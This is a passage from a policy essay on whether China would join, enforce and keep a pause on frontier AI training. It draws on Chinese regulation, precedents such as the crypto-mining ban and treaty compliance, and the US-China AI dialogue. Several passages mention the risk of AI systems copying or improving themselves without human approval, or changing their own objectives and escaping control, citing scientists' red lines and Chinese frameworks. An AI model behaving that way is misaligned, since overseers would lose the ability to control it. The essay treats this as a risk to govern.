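In May 2026, Concordia AI found that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A company with that goal and no published threshold for stopping seems unlikely to pause voluntarily.

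### The push for adoption

The government is asking companies and local officials to use AI much more. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A year later, a vice minister said AI was already largely integrated across industry, from research and design to production and maintenance (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026).

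This plan is less of an obstacle to a pause than it looks, because factories can adopt existing models, which a pause on training would not take off the market. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, sees the race as a decade-long contest over who supplies AI to developing countries, who sets the rules and whose industries use it best. She writes in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that this view helps explain Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases". If Chinese leaders see the race this way, they would lose less from a halt to frontier training than a government that expects superintelligence to decide the outcome.

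China would still lose something by limiting frontier training, because agents that can run a business process unsupervised need better models than most firms have now, and every industry that comes to depend on AI adds to the demand for better models. In a June 2025 paper on CnAISDA, the Carnegie Endowment judged that safety had become a legitimate policy concern in China but ranked below economic growth. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised by AI Safety in China, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

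### Could Beijing make its own companies stop?

If Beijing agreed to a pause, it would have to enforce it on several competing developers. Its ban on cryptocurrency mining is the best available test of whether it could, because mining, like training, needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Miners' computers make vast numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the first miner to solve it earns new bitcoin. In May 2021, a State Council committee called for a crackdown. Over the following weeks, provincial governments cut off power to mines and ordered them to close.

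According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's reported share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July and August. It rose to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022.

The reported drop to zero and the later rebound are both somewhat misleading, because the Cambridge researchers located miners by the internet addresses from which they connected to large mining pools. A miner in Sichuan who connected through a foreign server counted as foreign. The researchers thought it likely that some miners had never stopped, hid at first, and then grew confident enough to connect through servers in China. But mining did fall sharply. The computing power of the whole bitcoin network, which can be estimated from how fast it solves puzzles regardless of where miners are, dropped by roughly half between May and early July. Beijing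 closed a great many mines within weeks but failed to get rid of the rest. The mining power that reappeared in September was equivalent to about 300,000 of the best machines then on sale. In October 2025, four years into the ban, China still had about 14 percent of the world's mining, according to industry figures reported by Reuters.

In one way, a ban on frontier training would be easier to enforce than a ban on cryptocurrency mining. Mining divides into independent guesses, so a miner can run a few hundred machines in a warehouse and move them when inspectors come. A frontier training run is much harder to split up and hide, and only a handful of Chinese companies could attempt one. The Chinese government knows which companies they are and where most of the large data centers are.

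In other ways, a halt to AI training would be harder to enforce than the ban on bitcoin mining. Chinese developers rent a lot of computing power abroad, where Beijing can punish the company but cannot cut off the electricity. Local officials may also protect businesses that bring investment. Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, was sentenced to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and for abusing his office to support a bitcoin-mining company. Cities that compete to host AI companies would have a stronger motive to ignore violations, because AI, unlike bitcoin, is a national priority.

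Beijing could halt the release of new public chatbots almost immediately and without a new law, because they need the CAC's approval. It has twice done this with video games, each of which needs a license to be sold in China. The regulator stopped issuing licenses for about nine months in 2018 and for more than eight months from July 2021, and even Tencent, the country's largest games company, had to wait. But studios kept developing games during the freezes, and AI developers could likewise keep training models. A freeze would make a new model less profitable, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

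The games industry also shows that commercial damage can make Beijing retreat. In December 2023, the regulator published draft limits on how much players could spend. Tencent and its rival NetEase lost tens of billions of dollars in market value in a day, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website a month later.

China's leadership can stop a company at very short notice when it cares enough. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, notes that regulators blocked the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute in 2020, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulation. The essay takes this as evidence that Chinese regulators are not independent. Enforcement of a pause would therefore depend on the leadership, since regulators could stop any developer in the country with its backing but could not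 hold out against a company it favored.

Beijing has even restricted its AI companies' access to computing power. Schaefer mentions its "hard line" on imports of Nvidia chips, which Chinese developers badly want. The import policy is the closest precedent for a pause, since it makes AI developers accept slower progress for a national goal, which is to end China's dependence on American chips so that Chinese companies can develop AI without American permission.

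Checking compliance with a pause would take skills that Chinese regulators have had little reason to develop. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, but it does not let them examine a model that the company keeps in-house. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names at least eight Chinese bodies with some role in AI, including the army, and warns that bodies with authority over AI may lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. It finds similar confusion in Washington. The Chinese government is developing safety tests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported on a state-led benchmark for large models, and according to AI Safety in China, a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its own benchmark.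 To enforce a limit on compute, officials would also need records of who uses which chips, and for how long.

### Power to stop companies and the wish to do so

Beijing could probably halt large training runs inside China if its leaders were determined to, but would have more trouble with runs abroad. This ability is little evidence that they want to halt them. They restrained bitcoin miners, games companies and Ant over activities they regarded as harmful, disloyal or dispensable, whereas they are trying to build frontier AI. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither Beijing nor Washington agreed to slow anything down at their September 2026 summit.

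China's existing rules therefore offer almost no reassurance about a unilateral pause, because they give Chinese developers no legal reason to stop training if Americans stop.

Beijing's power over its companies is more useful for a mutual pause. It makes a Chinese company less likely to break the agreement against the government's wishes, at least with a training run large enough to need a major domestic data center. But it would not prevent a breach that the government itself ordered, and the same power would let the government order companies to keep the breach secret.

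## What have Chinese officials and researchers said about a pause?

People in China began responding to the pause proposal within days of the 2023 letter, and they disagreed with one another. By 4 April, 566 of them had filled in an anonymous online questionnaire about it. Yi Zeng, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three colleagues published the results as the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

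| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for in the published results | 6.88% | 39 |

A third of the respondents wanted some kind of pause, and slightly fewer opposed one. Among those who worked on large models, 46 percent were opposed. The percentages for that group are consistent with a total of about 70 people, so if four of them had answered differently, the result could have changed by almost six points.

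Supporters worried that nobody understood large models or could control them, and some feared for human survival. Opponents thought that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that regulation could go on alongside development, or that the technology was overrated. Some thought a real stop was impossible. The main reasons the Center lists do not include the argument that dominated the American debate, that a foreign rival would carry on and win. The closest comment, from the supporters' side, was that large models were dangerous as a tool of competition between nations.

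These results are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. Zeng and his colleagues do not explain how they found their respondents, who were clearly unusual. About 85 percent had used products based on large models, at a time when Baidu had not yet opened Ernie Bot to the public and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether any respondents had influence over policy. Zeng and his colleagues also asked an easy question, whether respondents supported the letter's pause. They did not ask whether China should stop if the United States did not, or while Washington was restricting China's supply of chips.

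The survey is evidence that some people in China would favor stopping, but it found far more agreement about regulation. Almost 91 percent of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, as did 81 percent of those who worked on such models. The government then took a similar course, setting rules for public services but no limit on training.

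### Chinese scientists who signed joint statements

Some Chinese professionals signed the letter, according to the Center, which does not name them. More prominent Chinese scientists later signed other statements. In May 2023, Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, began in Britain in October 2023. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the first statement together with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked governments to require registration of the most capable models, and recommended red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. At the second meeting, in Beijing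 in March 2024, participants specified some of these lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

Yao and Zhang also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The ban would have no end date, which makes the statement more demanding than the 2023 letter, but developers could keep training any model that fell short of superintelligence.

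These signatures show that eminent scientists in China can publicly support stopping dangerous AI. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of the government. The closest an official came to supporting this was in July 2023, when China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must keep the ability to halt AI at critical moments. He was describing a safeguard and did not suggest that AI should be halted at that time.

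### The response to Amodei's essay

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei made a more specific proposal, asking developers in democracies to slow down and Washington to cut off China's access to chips. Two days later, China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in the field. As Stan observes, the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

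The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted experts who took the same view. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He argued that Amodei concedes a slowdown will one day need China's help, yet openly wants a bigger American lead. Stan reports that Xiao Qian, an AI governance researcher at Tsinghua, noted that Chinese open-source models compete commercially with Anthropic's.

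A second article in the paper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), appeared on 16 September, after House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. The experts it quotes saw no real disagreement between Johnson and Amodei, since both wanted to keep America ahead. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

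Ma's prediction has proved partly wrong. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and Altman says OpenAI has slowed its internal work too. But these are small steps, and neither company has stopped trying to stay ahead.

The experts in these articles discuss American motives at length but say very little about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Others in the Chinese system were taking that danger seriously. On 14 September, the same day foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering", the standards committee TC260 published its Framework 3.0, which warns that people may lose the ability to control self-improving AI. So although the official reaction strongly suggests that Beijing distrusts Amodei, it does little to show that Beijing thinks the risk is imaginary.

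### Can a country ask its rival to slow down while cutting off its chips?

Xiang's complaint about cooperation and containment is the strongest part of the Chinese response. Both countries could keep buying chips during a pause on training. The Institute for Progress expected the United States, with chip controls in place, to add at least ten times as much computing power as China in 2026. If both countries kept adding chips at those rates during a one-year pause, American developers could restart with a much larger advantage than before. Chinese developers would also have no new American models to learn from during the pause. A Chinese leader who feared AI as much as Amodei does could still reject a pause on those terms.

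The formula for a Western pause also applies to China, where P, R and L are now the values to China of a mutual pause, a race and pausing alone. China should pause if the chance that the United States keeps its promise is above (R − L)/(P − L). The illustrative values below assume that permanent chip controls would hurt China more in a mutual pause than in a race, because during a race China can partly make up for missing chips by copying.

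| American chip controls | P | R | L | Chance of American compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Stay in place whatever China does | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Lifted if China joins, restored if the deal fails | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 33% |

With these values, permanent controls increase the trust China needs to join a pause. Controls that Washington would lift if China joined reduce it, because they make racing worse for China without making the pause worse.

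Americans who want both the controls and a slowdown have two replies. The first, Amodei's, is that the controls would let the United States slow down for longer, whether or not Beijing agrees to anything. That is a sound reason for controls if the United States slows down alone, but it gives China no reason to join.

The other reply is that the controls are leverage. Amodei made this kind of argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead, partly by blocking its adversaries' access to chips, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing.

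It is hard to use the same controls for both slack and leverage, because they provide slack only while they stay in force and leverage only if China believes Washington would lift them. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that now. Amodei has asked for tighter controls immediately, and his plan leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last step.

The leverage may also be smaller than it looks. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under license, and that there was "a paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own chip industry. An offer of more H200s would therefore be worth little to Beijing. Chinese developers do want access to the better chips in foreign data centers, but their government would not necessarily make concessions to get it for them.

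Chinese distrust has not prevented talks. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help manage risks"), published on 12 November 2026, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. But it also argued for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits.

### "Development is paramount"

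On 30 November, Amodei and Altman each published an essay about the pace of AI development, and Chinese experts responded two days later at a forum in Hong Kong. Faisal (2026) retells the South China Morning Post's report of the event in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, was the bluntest, saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another".

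Gao did allow an exception: he would restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Those are among the systems that supporters of a pause fear most, so a strict reading of his exception could cover much of frontier research. He evidently didn't intend that, but the exception leaves his government something to negotiate about.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few company chiefs set the pace of AI development. He thought evidence and market forces should decide it, and that AI should have strict safety requirements like those of civil aviation. That comparison is less favorable to rapid development than Gong suggests, since aviation regulators can bar a new aircraft from carrying passengers until its maker has shown it is safe. But they let the maker keep designing and testing it, and a pause on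 training would stop the equivalent work in AI.

The moderator, Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, came closest to dissenting. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao's position, because a regulator who restricts only the systems that can escape their limits has to recognise those systems before they escape. Xue did not endorse a slowdown in the remarks Faisal reports, but his warning is one of the main arguments for one.

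Gao's seat on the advisory committee makes his view a better guide to official thinking than an anonymous survey. But he speaks as an adviser, and the proposal he rejected came from two American companies rather than from any government.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They next discussed them in September 2026, for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed there on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. He hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, including rogue AI agents and non-state hackers, as the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports.

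President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. As it ended, both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House made its announcement late on 25 September, and China made its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version calls it AI throughout. On 28 September, China described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

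An incident channel could help a later pause by giving each government somebody to call if it saw signs of a forbidden training run, but the channel as announced does much less. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

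The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US government, like China's, was therefore unwilling to limit its developers.

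### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had scheduled the next exchange for November. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

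Bessent announced the one concrete result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This extends a principle from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

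It is much less clear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' report of the interview, describes one or mentions any exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The American rule on rented chips took effect on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right, because keeping a person in charge of a missile launch does not make either country lose its place in the AI race, while a limit on training would. Xi's willingness to meet Trump that day shows that chip controls do not rule out agreements that require little sacrifice from either country.

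### Does Beijing think it is racing toward general AI?

The China objection usually assumes that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as it can. Some Chinese companies are trying to do this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025.

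The public evidence fits a government that wants to be self-sufficient in AI and to use it everywhere, but has not staked its future on reaching AGI first. The government's AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI development should focus on applications. However, the city of Beijing has backed an institute devoted to general AI since 2020, and Framework 3.0 treats rapid self-improvement as something that may already be starting. Chinese leaders may also have unpublished plans.

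If that is right, the Chinese government would give up less by limiting training and gain less by cheating, but it would also feel less need for a limit. If it doubts that superintelligence is close, it will naturally suspect that Americans who want everyone to slow down are trying to protect their lead, which is how the Global Times' experts explained Amodei's essay. Warnings might change its mind about the danger, but they would be more convincing from scientists such as Yao than from an American company that sells a rival product.

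### Would China refuse a negotiated slowdown too?

Chinese officials have rejected a plan in which the United States would set the pace, keep its lead and tighten its chip controls. They could still accept a pause with equal limits and some relief from the controls. Zhou Mi, one of the trade researchers Qi quotes, attacked American "zero-sum thinking" but called for coordination among major economies in the same article. Xi also asked Trump for coordination, but he named no limit that China would accept, and he gives up nothing by calling for human control.

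The refusals are still discouraging. If the leadership shares Gao's order of priorities, Beijing would want major concessions in return for any limit on training, probably including chips that Washington regards as the main source of its advantage. No Chinese official has proposed a halt on other terms either, though that would have been an easy way to embarrass Washington while Trump was calling the slowdown a conspiracy.

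The statements from the commerce ministry and Gao are fair evidence that China would carry on if the West stopped alone. They are much weaker evidence about a mutual pause, because the Trump administration itself opposes a slowdown and has not offered China one.

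## How well have China and other powers kept comparable agreements?

China has never signed an agreement to limit AI training, so the closest evidence of whether it would keep one is its record on promises about nuclear tests, hacking, trade and a gas that damages the ozone layer. How others could check each promise matters as much as whether China kept it, because a government may comply only where others can detect violations.

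### Nuclear tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. China kept testing until July 1996, when it held its 45th and last acknowledged test and then announced a moratorium. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small.

Both sides of the argument about a pause can use this history. When the United States stopped nuclear testing alone, China kept going, as objectors predict it would with AI. But the United States lost little by stopping, since it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests. China then accepted a freeze that left it far behind in test data, though its scientists had probably finished testing the smaller warheads they wanted by then. Beijing might also accept a freeze on AI training, but only after its developers had what they needed.

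Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so it is not in force and nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. In rock, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test could register as about 8 to 15 tons.

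The stations did record two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart, but the head of the organisation that runs the stations said the events were too weak to identify their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site, that could have been either an explosion or an earthquake. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext for American tests. That suspicion is reasonable, because DiNanno brought up President Trump's announcement that the United States would resume testing immediately before he accused China, but the accusation could still be true.

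If China did cheat, it probably gained something, but much less than it would have from open testing. Liang explains that tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests of between 100 and 1,000 tons can improve more advanced designs. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-run newspaper, treats the thirty-year moratorium as a sign of China's reliability. China has certainly kept the part of its promise that others can check, by giving up large tests, but nobody outside China can be sure that it has kept the rest.

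That doubt has led American officials to raise the suspected nuclear testing with China in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The United States has also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test, Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. More than five years passed between the alleged test and the public accusation.

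### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) lists a ministerial dialogue and a hotline, much like the arrangements Trump and Xi announced in 2026, but no inspections. China made the promise under pressure. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* recounts that Washington seemed ready to impose sanctions that would have overshadowed Xi's visit, and Beijing sent a top Communist Party official to negotiate.

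The security company FireEye then examined 72 hacking groups that it suspected of operating from China or working in its interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so compliance alone can't explain it. The report attributes the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hackers and pressure from the US government.

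Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan in the nine months after the pledge. The pledge covered only theft for commercial gain, so whether they violated it depends on what they wanted the data for. Some of them were interested in navigation software, which could help an air force or a manufacturer. A pause that set a limit in FLOP would avoid this problem, because the size of a training run does not depend on anyone's motive.

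In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations, and the public evidence fits both. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win goodwill while it moved the work, as it already planned to, from clumsy military hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have cut back sincerely and then lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese companies. If Beijing was only hiding its hackers better, its apparent compliance is almost no evidence that it would honor a pause. If it was reacting to the trade war, a pause might hold for as long as Washington kept China's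 incentives intact.

### Purchases of American goods

China did worst on the promise that was easiest to check. In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, it agreed to buy at least $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent, according to a study covered by The Jakarta Post (2022). That is about $14 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 rate.

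The target was unrealistic from the start. WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, a repost of the study, notes that the promised increase for 2021 was more than 60 percent larger than the one for 2020, and that exporters first had to win back customers they had lost in the trade war. The pandemic made the target even harder to meet. But monthly trade figures showed China falling behind, and Washington did little about it. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended (USTR 2025).

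A similar pattern has appeared in 2026. China has almost met its soybean target but probably won't fulfil a wider pledge to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, according to *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good, 2026). Beijing says further purchases depend on tariff cuts that the two countries agreed in September. It evidently treats such promises as instalments in a continuing bargain, and would probably treat a pause the same way if Washington had offered looser chip controls in return.

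### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Because it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has joined, required China and other developing countries to stop producing it by 2010, with narrow exceptions. Governments report their own production figures, and no international inspectorate looks for secret factories.

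Global emissions of the banned chemical rose from about 2013, when they should have been falling slowly as old foam and refrigeration equipment released what was left in them. American scientists published this finding in May 2018. They suspected new production in East Asia but could not identify the country from their remote stations.

Measurements from two stations downwind of China helped trace the source of a global increase in CFC-11 emissions. One station is at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and the other is on Hateruma, in the far south of Japan. Both record a steady background level of CFC-11, with spikes when the wind brings polluted air. An international team used the timing and size of the spikes, along with computer models of the weather, to work out where the air had been and which pattern of emissions would best explain the readings. In May 2019, the team reported that much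 of the increase came from eastern China, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The scientists could not tell which industry was responsible. Journalists and environmental investigators had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas illegally, and Chinese authorities had found and closed some of the factories producing it.

Emissions then fell:

| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
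|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 |

Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, were higher than expected in the region after 2013 and began to fall one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did. CFC-11 production therefore probably fell in 2017 and 2018, and some of that decline may have come before the public exposure. Reporting and the government's response still seem to best explain why the recovery was so complete.

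This is the most encouraging of the Chinese cases, because outsiders found the breach without needing anyone's permission and it ended. But it also shows how slow detection can be, since five years passed before anyone reported the rise and six before anyone publicly traced it to eastern China. By 2019, foam and equipment there held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before the breach, about 22 times the region's emissions that year, and most of it will eventually escape. A forbidden AI model would also still exist after it was discovered.

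The success also depended on where the monitoring stations happened to be. The Conversation (2019) points to gaps in the global network for detecting such emissions. A factory with no station downwind might have kept emitting for longer.

### What the Soviet Union did

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They signed nothing and set up no inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest man-made explosion in history.

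A test series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists had been getting ready while the moratorium was still in force. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere for nearly eight months. In March 1962, President Kennedy vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

This is the closest historical match for the fear that China would join a pause, prepare, and leave when it was ready. The Americans needed to see the Soviet preparations, or to stay ready to resume their own tests. Better detection of explosions would not have helped, because the Soviet tests were never secret.

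The same three countries did better in 1963, when they signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the countries could monitor compliance from a distance. They largely kept to it. China refused to sign, exploded its first bomb a year later and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that signing an agreement does not guarantee compliance. It has banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, yet secretly expanded a weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories presented as civilian. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the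 truth but could not prove it, and they learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

Western countries came through that breach fairly well. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, partly because he thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In the earlier formula, L was not much below R, so the United States could tolerate being wrong about Soviet compliance. Few people who cite China as a reason not to pause think L is that close to R for AI.

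### Would Washington keep its side?

China's leaders also have to estimate how likely the United States is to keep an agreement, and they have good reason to worry. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 anyway and restored the sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

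That is an uncomfortable precedent for any deal that trades limits on Chinese training for looser chip controls. Even if inspectors confirmed that China was complying fully, a later president could bring the controls back.

The United States has also left several arms control treaties. In 2002 it withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defenses. It left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it, and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. The Senate had approved all three, but presidents withdrew without asking it again, so ratification would give Beijing little assurance. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* notes. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but Trump said in October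 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

Most of these were withdrawals done openly and allowed by the treaties. Because America has an advantage in chips, Beijing would have reason to guard against such a withdrawal from a pause by demanding a long notice period, or limits on adding computing power during the pause.

### Verification, stakes and control at home

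| Agreement | How others could check | Breach | Time before others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's test moratorium | Seismic stations | Alleged but unproven | Over five years until the public accusation |
| 2015 cyber pledge | Victims and security companies | Probable | Unclear; at most about three years |
| Phase One purchases | Trade statistics | Certain | Almost none |
| Montreal Protocol (CFC-11) | Air measurements | Certain, by factories | About five years |
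| 1958–61 test moratorium | Seismic stations and air samples | Open resumption | None for the tests; months for the preparations |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | Certain, by the state | Four years until the first strong evidence; 17 until the admission |

A large training run takes weeks or months, so a developer could start and finish several in the time it took to expose most of these breaches. Detection as slow as in the CFC-11 case would come too late to help with a six-month pause. This is a reason to ask for better monitoring than any of these agreements had, and a strong reason not to rely on a promise alone.

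Fast detection is not enough either. China was visibly missing its Phase One targets, but Washington let the two-year period run out. By contrast, Beijing closed illegal CFC-11 factories after foreign scientists and reporters exposed the problem, perhaps because the country lost very little by closing them.

The stakes seem to explain a good deal of China's behavior. Foam makers had substitutes for CFC-11, and China began its nuclear test moratorium when it was ready to stop testing. Commercial secrets remained valuable after the 2015 hacking agreement, and the hacking resumed. Frontier AI is worth much more than any of these. But low stakes do not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban even though Nixon thought the weapons nearly useless.

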